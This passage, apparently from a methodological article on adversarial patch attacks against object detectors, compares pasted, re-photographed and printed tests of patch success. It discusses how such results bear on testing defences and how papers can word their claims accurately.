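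A pasted test can also understate how well a printed patch works. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, the overlay had a lower success rate than the printed patch in six of the eight groups, by up to 16 percentage points, even though its overall success rate was higher.

Unequal samples may explain other exceptions. In APRICOT, patches made for one detector produced the intended label on another more often when printed than when pasted, but Braunegg and colleagues photographed some patches many more times than others.

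Even a printed test can underestimate how well an attack would work with other equipment. When Jan and colleagues replaced their inkjet with a higher-resolution laser printer, their attack's success rate rose from 91% to 97%. The rate for the attack that used EOT without the network rose more, from 78% to 91%.

"Probably optimistic" is therefore a better description of most pasted rates than "upper bound". To measure an upper bound, a test must let the attacker optimise a separate patch for each photograph, using any pixel values and the largest size and best position that a real patch could have. Even then, the optimiser may miss the best patch, so the measured rate only estimates the bound.

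### Testing defences with pasted patches

Giving the attacker unrealistic freedom, as *Minority Reports Defense* does, is less of a problem when testing a defence. A defence that withstands patches no printer could make will probably withstand weaker printed ones.

A pasted result can stand in for a printed one only if the attack is strong. On the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, small patches made for an ordinary YOLOF succeeded on 3.2% of the real signs in *REAP*. Patches made for the Faster R-CNN itself succeeded on 5.1% when there was one for each type of sign, and on 16.0% when there was one for each individual sign. The 16.0% figure is the most useful worst case, although a real attacker could not make a new sticker for every photograph.

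The large pasted patch fooled the adversarially trained YOLOF on 64.3% of real signs. That is reason enough not to call the defence secure against patches of that size without further evidence, but it does not show that a printed patch would succeed as often.

A defence can also pass a test with pasted patches by recognising signs of pasting. A filter that detects unnaturally sharp borders might remove every pasted patch but miss a printed one whose edge the lens has softened. Giving the attacker more freedom fixes this only if the attacker knows about the filter and can blur the border.

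*REAP* contains a possible example. The adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with a small one, so the patch made signs easier to find. The team suspects that the detector overfitted to certain patches during training. It may have learned that such patterns usually appear on road signs. A printed patch with duller colours might not give the same clue, so only a printed test would show whether the defence still worked.

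Developers of defences can therefore do most of their testing with pasted patches, then print a few of the strongest to check that the defence responds the same way to the printed versions.

### Matching the wording to the test

The table uses invented results to show how far each kind of test can support a claim.

| Test | What a paper can say | What it cannot yet say |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted test | "Pasted onto 500 photographs of cars that the detector had found, the patch hid 80% of them, compared with 10% for a grey square." | "The patch hides cars from cameras." |
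| Re-photographed composite | "The attack still worked on 60% of the pictures after we printed and photographed them with this equipment." | "The patch works on real cars." |
| Printed test | "On three parked cars, 5 to 15 metres away in daylight, the printed patch hid the car in 36 of 90 scenes and a plain sheet in 18." | "The patch has a real-world success rate of 40%." |

Authors often call a patch "physical" or "physically realisable" when they have only simulated changes to it or penalised unprintable colours. "Designed for printing" is more accurate. "Robust" also needs a qualifier, such as "robust to simulated rotations of up to 20 degrees".

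Purnekar and colleagues call their composite test a "simplified proxy" for an attack with a real number plate, and explain that a closer test would print only the plate and mount it on a car. Claims about printed trials need the same care. A few photographs of successful attacks support saying that a patch can work, but reporting a success rate requires the number of attempts, including the failures.

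When a printed trial is too small to settle the matter, researchers can say so. Shrestha and colleagues write that the relationship between their simulated and printed results "remains open". They also list causes that they cannot separate with their data, including how the simulation handles light and materials, the printer, and the difference between a toy vehicle and a real one outdoors.

Published results differ too much for a standard discount to convert pasted rates into printed ones. The adversarial T-shirts kept about 77% of their pasted effect when printed, and Biton and colleagues' stickers kept about 23%. The roof patch that Du and colleagues tested in a side street lowered objectness by 71% when pasted. If it had kept 77% or 23% of that effect, the printed patch would have lowered objectness by 55% or 16%, but the measured reduction was 73%.

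The factor also varies within a single study. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, the ratio of the printed success rate to the overlay's was 0.003 for close views from the side and 2.4 for distant views at a moderate angle. For the same patches, the overlay's rate was therefore far too high an estimate of the printed rate from one position and far too low from another.

Averaging all the published factors would not solve the problem. The studies measured different things, including confidence, objectness and success rates, and a factor for one does not apply to another. Each factor also depends on the patch's detail and colours, its size in the picture, and how far the pasted version pushed the score past the threshold. Researchers often print only their best patches, so the published factors do not represent patches in general.

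A tester can estimate how much to discount a particular patch's pasted result by printing the patch and running a matched comparison of the two versions on a sample of scenes. A small sample will leave the estimate very uncertain.
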